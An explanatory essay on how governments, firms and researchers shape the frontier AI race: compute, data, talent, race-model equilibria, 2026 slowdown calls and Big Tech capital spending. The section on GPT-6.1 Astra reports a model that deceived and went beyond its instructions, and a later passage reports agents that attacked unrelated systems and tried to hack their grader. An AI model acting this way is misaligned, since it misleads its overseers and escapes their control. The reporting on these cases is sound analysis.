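# Governments, firms and researchers in the race for frontier AI: their goals, resources and limits

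## What a frontier model requires and who the three actors are

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that ranks among the most capable at a given time. A few firms train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three kinds of actor shape what these firms build and how fast: governments, which hold legal authority; the firms themselves, which hold most of the money and computers; and researchers, who know how to build and examine models. A person or organisation can belong to more than one group, and members of the same group often want different things.

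### From raw data to a released model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. To set the weights, engineers feed the network examples, measure its errors, and let an algorithm adjust the weights a little each time to reduce the errors. The trained model is in practice a very large file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it.

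The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material, filter it and remove duplicates. Developers then pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Post-training makes the resulting base model useful. People rate its answers or supply good ones, and software rewards it for correct solutions in mathematics or code. This stage takes less computing power (compute) and far more human labour than pre-training. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then connect it to an interface, filters and tools, release it, and continue to monitor and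 update it.

Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can later withdraw that access. If it instead publishes the weights as an open-weight model for anyone to download, it cannot recall copies that others have made.

The training run that produces a released model is a small part of the work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the firms never released.

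### The inputs

Money comes first because it buys several of the other requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of a developer's budget goes on chips, owned or rented, and the electricity to run them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, compiled three developers' 2025 spending from company filings and press reports. Compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses, 62% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year and 57% of MiniMax's in the first three quarters. Staff accounted for 23% at Z.ai and 15% at MiniMax over the same periods. The Anthropic figure is the least certain because it rests on leaked projections.

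Data is harder to buy in quantity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, cites projections that developers could exhaust the stock of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and finds no definitive evidence that artificial data can fully replace it in pre-training. Better data selection helps. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, but OLMo matches it on several benchmarks because its developers carefully pruned and curated its data.

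Skilled people are scarce for a different reason. Much of the practical knowledge needed to train large models isn't in textbooks, as Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* points out, so firms have to hire people who already have it.

The two remaining inputs are legal permission and trust, neither of which appears in a developer's accounts. Developers need permission to build data centres and connect them to the grid, train on other people's writing, import chips, employ foreign staff and sell the product. They also lose paying customers when users distrust their models, and local residents who distrust a data centre can try to block it. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, installed dozens of gas turbines to power its Colossus site in Memphis, civil rights groups protested that it was worsening the air in a predominantly Black neighbourhood, according to Free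 Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026).

### Governments, firms and researchers

A government is several bodies with separate powers, and they may want different things from AI firms. A legislature passes statutes and approves spending. An executive issues rules, negotiates abroad and signs contracts. A military buys systems and wants them to work in war. Regulators enforce particular laws on competition, privacy or pollution, and courts can overturn what any of the others has done. One body can support a firm while another restricts it. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but the firm's turbines must still comply with air pollution law.

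Firms fall into groups that are at least as distinct. Frontier developers train the models. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft own large data centres and rent out their compute. Chip companies design and manufacture the processors, and investors provide capital in the hope of a return. Some of these firms earn their income from others. Fortune (2026) put the margin that the big cloud companies earn on developers' compute at more than 30%. Cloud companies do not depend on frontier developers alone, since Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some firms have more than one of these roles. Google designs chips, rents out compute and trains its own models. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, trains the Grok models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, two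 of its rivals.

Researchers work in universities, in non-profits and inside the firms, and their employer affects what they can know. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), for example, has nine authors, who work at several universities and at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. They set out to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, but found no public data on how much compute developers use to run models for research, and they list figures they would like the firms to publish. Researchers inside a firm can see such figures but usually may not share them. They can leave, though, and Free Malaysia Today reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers left xAI in the months after SpaceX absorbed it.

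### How the lead passed from universities to firms

Universities once built most of the notable AI models. The evidence comes largely from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, Epoch AI considers a model notable if it meets at least one of five criteria: it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, had over a million monthly users, had historical significance, or cost more than a million dollars to train. A model is classed as industry if its authors work for private firms, and as a collaboration if at least 30% of them come from academia and at least 30% from industry.

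Academia still released most of the significant models in 2014, according to an earlier edition of Stanford's index cited in Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims* (2023). For 2022, that edition counted 32 from industry and three from academia. Industry produced 60% of notable models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The count for 2025 was 87 from industry, five from collaborations, two from other bodies and one from a university. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) released the most.

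These numbers are not fully comparable across editions of the index, because Epoch AI keeps adding old and new models and each edition uses a different snapshot. The cost criterion also favours firms, since a model can qualify just by being expensive. Neither problem is large enough to explain a ratio of 87 to one. Industry's share of the very largest models also rose, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to a count published by Brookings.

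The most likely cause is the price of the inputs. On one standard image-recognition benchmark, industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. Canada's national computing platform for academics could meet only about 20% of the demand for the relevant chips. Researchers went where the computing power was, and the share of new AI PhDs recruited by industry rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020. Basic research and product development overlap too closely in AI for universities to keep the first and leave the second to companies, as they could have in many other fields. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and firms were building it into products almost immediately.

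Universities have lost the ability to build a frontier model themselves, but they still contribute to AI research. Academia led in highly cited research in the 2025 edition of the index, and universities and companies draw on each other's ideas. Epoch AI notes that the big developers continue to follow the academic literature.

### Why the scarcest input sets the pace

A project with plenty of money can still stall, because the inputs complement each other: chips are of little use without people to design experiments, and neither helps if the data centre has no permit. The simplest way to write this down is

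output = min(compute/a, talent/b, permission/c)

where a, b and c are the amounts of each input that one unit of output needs. The smallest of the three ratios fixes the output, and a surplus of anything else sits idle.

A hypothetical developer measures its output in large experiments per year. Each experiment needs 1,000 chips, five skilled researchers and 2 megawatts of electricity. The developer has 40,000 chips, 100 researchers and a permit for 60 megawatts.

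| Case | Chips allow | Researchers allow | Permit allows | Experiments per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Twice the chips | 80 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Twice the researchers | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Twice the researchers and the permit | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If investors double the budget but every suitable researcher already has a job and won't leave it, the developer spends the new money on chips and its output stays at 20. If it could double its researchers instead, output would rise to 30 and the permit would become the constraint. Higher salaries might attract researchers from a competitor, but the competitor would then be short of them, since the total number of suitable researchers grows only as fast as universities and firms can train them.

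In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). By Fortune's account, SpaceX had more compute than Grok could use, and Anthropic had more users than it could serve. It is less clear which input SpaceX lacked. It was short of customers and had lost staff, but *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the trouble was technical, with delays and mismatched chips when engineers tried to link Colossus 1 to other sites. SpaceX also still had some use for compute, since it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, according to its stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026). On any of these readings, the chips at Colossus 1 were worth more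 to Anthropic, which had the other inputs but lacked chips.

The minimum rule is too strict wherever a developer can use more of one input to make up for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the minimum rule holds exactly. Between 0 and 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. A standard formula that covers the whole range, for compute K and labour L, is

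F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where γ is the weight on compute (at σ = 1 exactly, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ)). Apply it to the invented developer, leaving the permit aside, measuring both inputs by the experiments they allow and weighting them equally. With σ = 0.5, twice the chips raise output by 20%, and no quantity of chips can raise it by more than 50%. With σ = 1, twice the chips raise it by 41%, and there is no ceiling.

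Nobody knows the true value of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024 as relative prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages and the firms moved towards it, which gave an estimate of 2.58, well into the range of substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. These experiments grew so large that the price of each rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value under the strict minimum rule.

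The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they took a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, one part research to three parts training, and applied it to every firm and year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, a flaw they acknowledge. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's later finding that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's compute spending on research and development that year, though the categories may not match. The 27 observations from four firms are too few to settle the question, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

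AI may be making frontier research less dependent on people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0 and 1. A capable enough AI system running on compute can replace a person in a given task. People remain a bottleneck, but the share of tasks that only they can do shrinks as AI improves. There are signs of this change at OpenAI, where spending on researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. How much research each dollar produces is unknown.

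Distillation is another substitute for developers behind the frontier. They copy a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, which saves much of the cost of discovery. This cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. Permission is the hardest input to replace. A developer can move to another country or generate its own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis, but the new site also needs permits, and xAI lost some of its neighbours' goodwill over the turbines.

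## What each actor wants

Governments, firms and researchers all give public reasons for what they do in AI. Giving reasons is easy, so their actions are better evidence of their goals, especially actions that lose them money, votes or a place in the race.

### Governments

Most governments want AI to strengthen their armies and economies, and elected ones also want to win the next election. Governments that depend on another country for chips or models also worry that the supply could stop, and may pay extra to have domestic producers. These goals conflict. A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to build quickly, but the risk of accidents and cyberattacks is a reason to slow down. Data centres bring investment, but many voters dislike them.

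In the United States, the administration's statements in 2026 mostly favoured speed. Trump held that AI needed no regulation, a view Noah (2026) called foolish in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, said developers were responsible for safety and described public fear of AI as "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Even so, the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The administration also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

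Seven weeks before the midterm elections, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced systems (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By early December, Congress had passed no new law on AI. The Democrats won both houses and take control in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). The election probably explains why legislators spoke up when they did, but it doesn't explain well why they passed no law, since voters were worried and a law would have given legislators something to show them.

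### Firms

A frontier developer needs revenue, or investors who expect revenue, to pay for compute. It wants first place because the best model attracts customers, capital and staff. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, his company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was also beating OpenAI.

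Some developers also have a founding mission. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's as a "race to the top", in which a company that builds carefully can publish its safety methods, attract the best people and so push competitors to copy it. He admits that this works better from the front, but that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. The mission therefore gives Anthropic one more reason to want first place, and a company that cared only about profit would usually do much the same things. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. Such sacrifices are the right kind of evidence that the mission affects its decisions, though this account comes from the company's own head.

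OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to human-level AI first. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. This legal form allows directors to sacrifice profit but does not compel them to, because only shareholders can sue directors who neglect the benefit, and shareholders lose money when directors honour it.

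### Researchers

Researchers want to make discoveries and get credit for them, which usually means publishing first. They also want good pay and enough compute to test their ideas. Most new AI PhDs now go to industry, which suggests that many will accept limits on what they can publish in return for pay and compute.

It is harder to establish how many researchers make safety a high priority. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed roughly 265 AI researchers about the governance of AI with subjective experience, meaning systems that could feel something. About 68% agreed that developers should adopt safeguards now. They split almost evenly on whether governments should regulate now, with 41% for and 40% against, and only 15% supported a ban. Because the survey concerned AI with subjective experience, these percentages don't carry over directly to frontier models in general.

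*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 long interviews, reports a similar reluctance to use compulsion. The interviewees doubted that "red lines" (fixed limits that developers must not cross) would work, and preferred rules requiring developers to disclose more. They agreed that automating AI research is a high-priority risk because it would make the other risks arrive sooner. Otherwise, their views differed by employer. Those at frontier developers regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged this, while academics were systematically sceptical. Closeness to the newest models or workplace culture may explain the difference, but 25 interviews cannot show which. The interviews also took place before the events of summer 2026, which changed some minds.

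*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a larger sample of 272 experts, but it selected them for their work on AI risk, and only nine reported working at a frontier developer. What people who build frontier models do and tell reporters is better evidence of their views. In July, employees of several developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help pace AI development. According to an Axios report that VandeHei and Allen summarise, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed in November that their employers could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

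Researchers' preferences can also change what firms want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to choose it. He reports that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He has a stake in this account, but it is plausible, since a developer short of skilled people has a commercial reason to care what they think of it.

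### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was expected to be a large improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

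GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task (reported in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* traces the decision to worries raised by OpenAI's own researchers. If so, the researchers' concern for safety prevailed over the firm's interest in a fast release.

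It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost some time and at most one version of the product. Businesses also have little use for an agent that deceives them and does things they did not ask for. Safety and product quality favoured the same decision, and we would learn more about the company's priorities from a case in which the two conflicted.

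In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's safety framework. GPT-6 Astra was on sale the next month. Outsiders have little means of telling whether OpenAI was satisfied that the safeguards were good enough or whether commercial pressure influenced its judgement.

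OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages, each with its own checks. A decision against release covers only the last stage, so the model can still help the developer's staff build the next one. In a race, that may be its most valuable use. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection holds even if one trusts the present managers, because their successors, or the same managers in a worse financial year, could choose differently without breaking any rule.

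### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

OpenAI withdrew the model while the industry's leaders were campaigning for slower development. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the company had already asked for someone to slow the race on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that drew in the other leaders. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, since about the summer, AI had been contributing so much to its own development that progress had accelerated sharply. Second, he was alarmed by the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet.

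Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer with the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of development, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

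On 30 November, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis again called for controls on AI. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

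Sacks replied to both rounds with the charge of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules on itself for its own benefit. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In November he also argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large developer can spread over one family of models but which would crush the many firms that make small custom ones. To illustrate, compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a firm that brings in $20 billion and all the revenue of a firm that brings in $20 million.

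Sacks's fixed-cost argument depends on whom the rules cover. Amodei writes of frontier AI, and a law restricted to frontier developers would cost the makers of small models nothing. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note, and a law that covered those would impose the burden Sacks describes. A law that capped everyone's rate of progress could also protect the leader against its large rivals, a possibility Sacks's argument leaves out. The existing ranking would tend to persist, and Anthropic was at the top of it. If the law delayed only developers with the most capable models, the others could catch up, and it would be odd for a leader to want that unless its stated concern about risk were sincere.

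*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product does, to a system of prior approval. Liability spares small firms the paperwork of approval and works well for ordinary harms. It works badly when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, because the company cannot pay for it. Amodei has damage of that kind in mind.

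Anthropic has met part of the dare. It postponed releases, delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks and, according to Parekh, adopted an internal version of the speed limit that lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. A firm that sincerely wants to slow down but fears that its competitors won't could be expected to leave such a gap, though a critic can also take it as proof of insincerity. A simple model of the race shows precisely why a sincere firm would wait less than it wants the law to require.

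### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

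A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so it doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team with capability x lowers its safety by a small amount ε, it beats all the others with probability ((x + ε)/μ)^(n−1), ignoring a small correction when x is close to μ. Averaged over all values of x, this cut raises the team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, whatever the number of teams.

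Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is

ε × se/μ

The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Its AI is now less safe by ε, which costs it

ε × 1/n

In equilibrium no team gains from a small change in either direction, so gain and cost are equal: se/μ = 1/n. Hence

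s = μ/(ne)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following results.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety, no information | Disaster risk, no information | Disaster risk, own capability known | Disaster risk, all capabilities known |
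|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% | 75% | 72% |

When teams know nothing about their own or each other's skill, more rivals and more enmity both raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains little by cutting corners. Information raises the risk in every row, because a team that knows it is weak gambles on low safety, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

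The case of two teams with e = 1 and no information shows why Sacks's dare is hard to accept. At the equilibrium of s = 0.5, each team's expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one team alone raises its safety to 0.6, its chance of winning falls to 0.405 and its expected value to 0.243. If both agree to complete safety, the risk of disaster disappears and each team's expected value doubles to 0.5. But a team that cheats by dropping its safety to 0.8 wins 68% of the time and gets 0.544, while the other gets 0.32. Both teams want the agreement, but neither has reason to keep it unless cheating can be detected and punished. A developer in this position would rationally slow down a little by itself and ask the government to impose a much larger slowdown on everyone.

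This means that asking for a law while doing less than the law would require is not evidence of bad faith, though Anthropic may still want a law that suits it.

### Who has most to fear from a rival's success

Nobody has measured e, but the goals described above give some idea of it. For an investor whose money is in a single developer, e may be close to 1. If a rival takes the whole market, the investment is as worthless as it would be after a disaster, provided the disaster is only financial. An investor with shares in several developers has a much lower e, as does anyone who takes "disaster" to mean mass death, which is far worse than losing a market.

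Chief executives have interests beyond the share price, including reputation and old quarrels. Musk once called Anthropic "evil" but later rented it his data centres, and in September he agreed with its chief executive, so his enmity evidently could change. In its charter, OpenAI in effect promised to drop all enmity towards any careful project that came close to building AGI first.

A mission can also raise enmity (e). In his essays, Amodei is fairly relaxed about which American company leads, but he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In September he wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. In the model's terms, he has low enmity towards OpenAI and high enmity towards the Chinese Communist Party. A company founded purely for profit might feel the reverse, since OpenAI competes more directly for its customers.

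Governments facing a military rival probably have the highest e. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Researchers probably lose the least when a rival succeeds, because they can change employers and learn from a competitor's published results. Credit is the exception, since it goes to whoever is first. Even so, a researcher who loses a race to publish still has a career, while a firm that loses a market may not survive. If governments, firms and researchers do differ in how much they stand to lose, risk depends partly on which of them decides how much safety is enough.

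### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, which the case of Anthropic contradicts. Teams know each other's capabilities exactly or not at all, and they reach equilibrium immediately, without the moves and countermoves of a real race. The model also caps enmity at e = 1, which excludes a government that would prefer a disaster to its enemy's victory.

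The model has deeper problems. It assumes that safety only slows a team down, but one reader in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world at all. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra support this objection. Readers there also asked for a government regulator, which the model lacks. The model draws each team's capability independently, whereas real developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods. It also assumes one winner and one moment of danger, but frontier developers release models every few months, and several of them can cause harm. The percentages in the table show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

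Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) replaces the single choice with a race of many rounds. In each round a team follows or ignores safety precautions, and the teams share the market's benefits in proportion to their speed. The probability of a disaster rises with the number of rounds in which the winner ignored precautions, so a team can ignore them once or twice at modest risk. This is closer than a single choice to how a developer gets into trouble.

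*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a promise by developers to give away part of any extreme profits, using the version of the original model in which everyone's capability is public. The promise makes winning worth less, so developers have less reason to take risks. It does not reduce enmity that has other sources, such as a government's fear of a rival's weapons.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats safety as something that research can increase. The paper draws on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea that development is safe while a developer's AI capability stays below the highest level the developer can handle safely. Racing raises capability faster and leaves less time for the research that raises the safe level, including research that AI models at each stage could do themselves. A slowdown would give that research more time. Amodei makes the same argument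 from experience. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted because the models were too weak to learn from, while today's are "an almost endless gold mine".

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two firms that choose how fast to advance when a disaster caused by either would hurt both. In their model, perpetual racing can be an equilibrium when the risk is low but not when it is high. This fits the events of 2026, when rivals who had agreed on little called for a slower pace soon after a frightening incident, though a coming election and an angry public gave them other reasons.

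Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because firms that have to keep to an agreed pace over time need to see whether the others are doing so. This is compatible with Armstrong's result that information is dangerous. The teams in that model choose once and cannot make a deal, so knowing a rival's strength can only tempt them to take fewer precautions. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could show firms whether the others are keeping to the pace, and would do so with less danger if they reported each developer's precautions but not how far ahead it was.

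## Money and the limits on spending it

Real teams, unlike those in the race model, can run out of money, and the reasons depend on who they are. A firm can keep spending as long as customers, lenders and shareholders supply the cash. The US government can raise more money than any firm through taxes and borrowing, but Congress has to approve its spending every year and often can't agree. Most researchers have to apply for the money they spend.

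### The cloud companies use up their spare cash

The largest sums in AI are capital expenditure, a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have given investors and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. News reports from late October match Fitzgerald's figures for the individual firms. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Amazon repeated its forecast of about $220 billion and that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave a figure of about $170 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) has the same range for Meta as Fitzgerald.

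| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January ($bn) | Forecast for 2026, made in October ($bn) | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | negative |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | positive |

The last column shows the strain on these companies' finances. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests any, and free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. For years these companies paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow and had plenty left over. Amazon (2026) generated $168.3 billion of operating cash in the 12 months to September, 29% more than in the year before, but spent so much on property and equipment, mainly for AI, that its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. By Fitzgerald's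 count, the four companies' combined 12-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

These companies are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its working life. A company that buys $6 billion of servers with a life of six years spends the cash at once, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year. Amazon had the highest operating margin in its history in the same quarter. The charges still reduce profit in later years, and Meta (2026) may be an early case. Its revenue rose 26%, its costs rose 68% and its operating income fell by more than a third, though depreciation is probably only part of the reason.

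In June, Epoch AI estimated when the cash would run out. It fitted growth rates to the filings of five companies (these four and Oracle) from the spring of 2023 to the spring of 2026, and found capital expenditure growing at about 70% a year and operating cash flow at about 23%. The ratio of the first to the second therefore grows by a factor of

1.70 / 1.23 ≈ 1.38 a year

and doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.38 ≈ 2.1 years. On these rates, a company that spends half its operating cash on new assets is about two years from spending all of it. Epoch AI put the crossing for the five together around the third quarter of 2026, with Alphabet (Google's parent company) following early in 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft a year after that.

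Alphabet and Meta went negative ahead of this schedule. That is only one quarter's result, and Google had also paid a European fine and built up stocks of the AI chips it sells. But the autumn results don't suggest that the two growth rates are converging. The four companies spent more than $210 billion from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

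### Lenders, shareholders and customers

A company with negative free cash flow can keep building, but it needs investors or lenders to agree to fund it. According to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026), analysts expect the five companies' annual capital expenditure to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their annual cash flow by only about $340 billion. The difference of about $194 billion a year has to come from any surplus they had in 2025 or from outside funding.

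Some of the money already comes from selling shares and borrowing. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling new shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The five companies issued $121 billion of US bonds in 2025, after averaging $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Those bond figures deserve some caution because they are Bank of America's, reported secondhand in *The Crossover* by the newsletter scenarica, but FactSet (2026) also describes a turn towards debt, share sales and leases.

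Leases let a company use a data centre without paying its full cost up front, but the payments last longer. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It is contributing about $8 billion and its partners the other $33 billion, and it will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

Customers' contracts help to justify this borrowing. Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue grew by 39% in a year, to $46 billion, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But some of the customers are AI developers that depend on investors. OpenAI gave up one source of money when Altman ruled out a public share sale in 2026. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Who Owns the Foundation?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia, the chip company, was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of financing so that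 OpenAI could lease a vast data centre in Ohio. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would have to pay the lenders and would also lose a customer, since it would presumably sell many of the chips in the data centre.

In circular financing, a supplier finances its own customer. This makes demand look stronger than it is, because some of the money spent on chips and data centres came from the companies that sell them. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, add that such deals may concentrate the market further.

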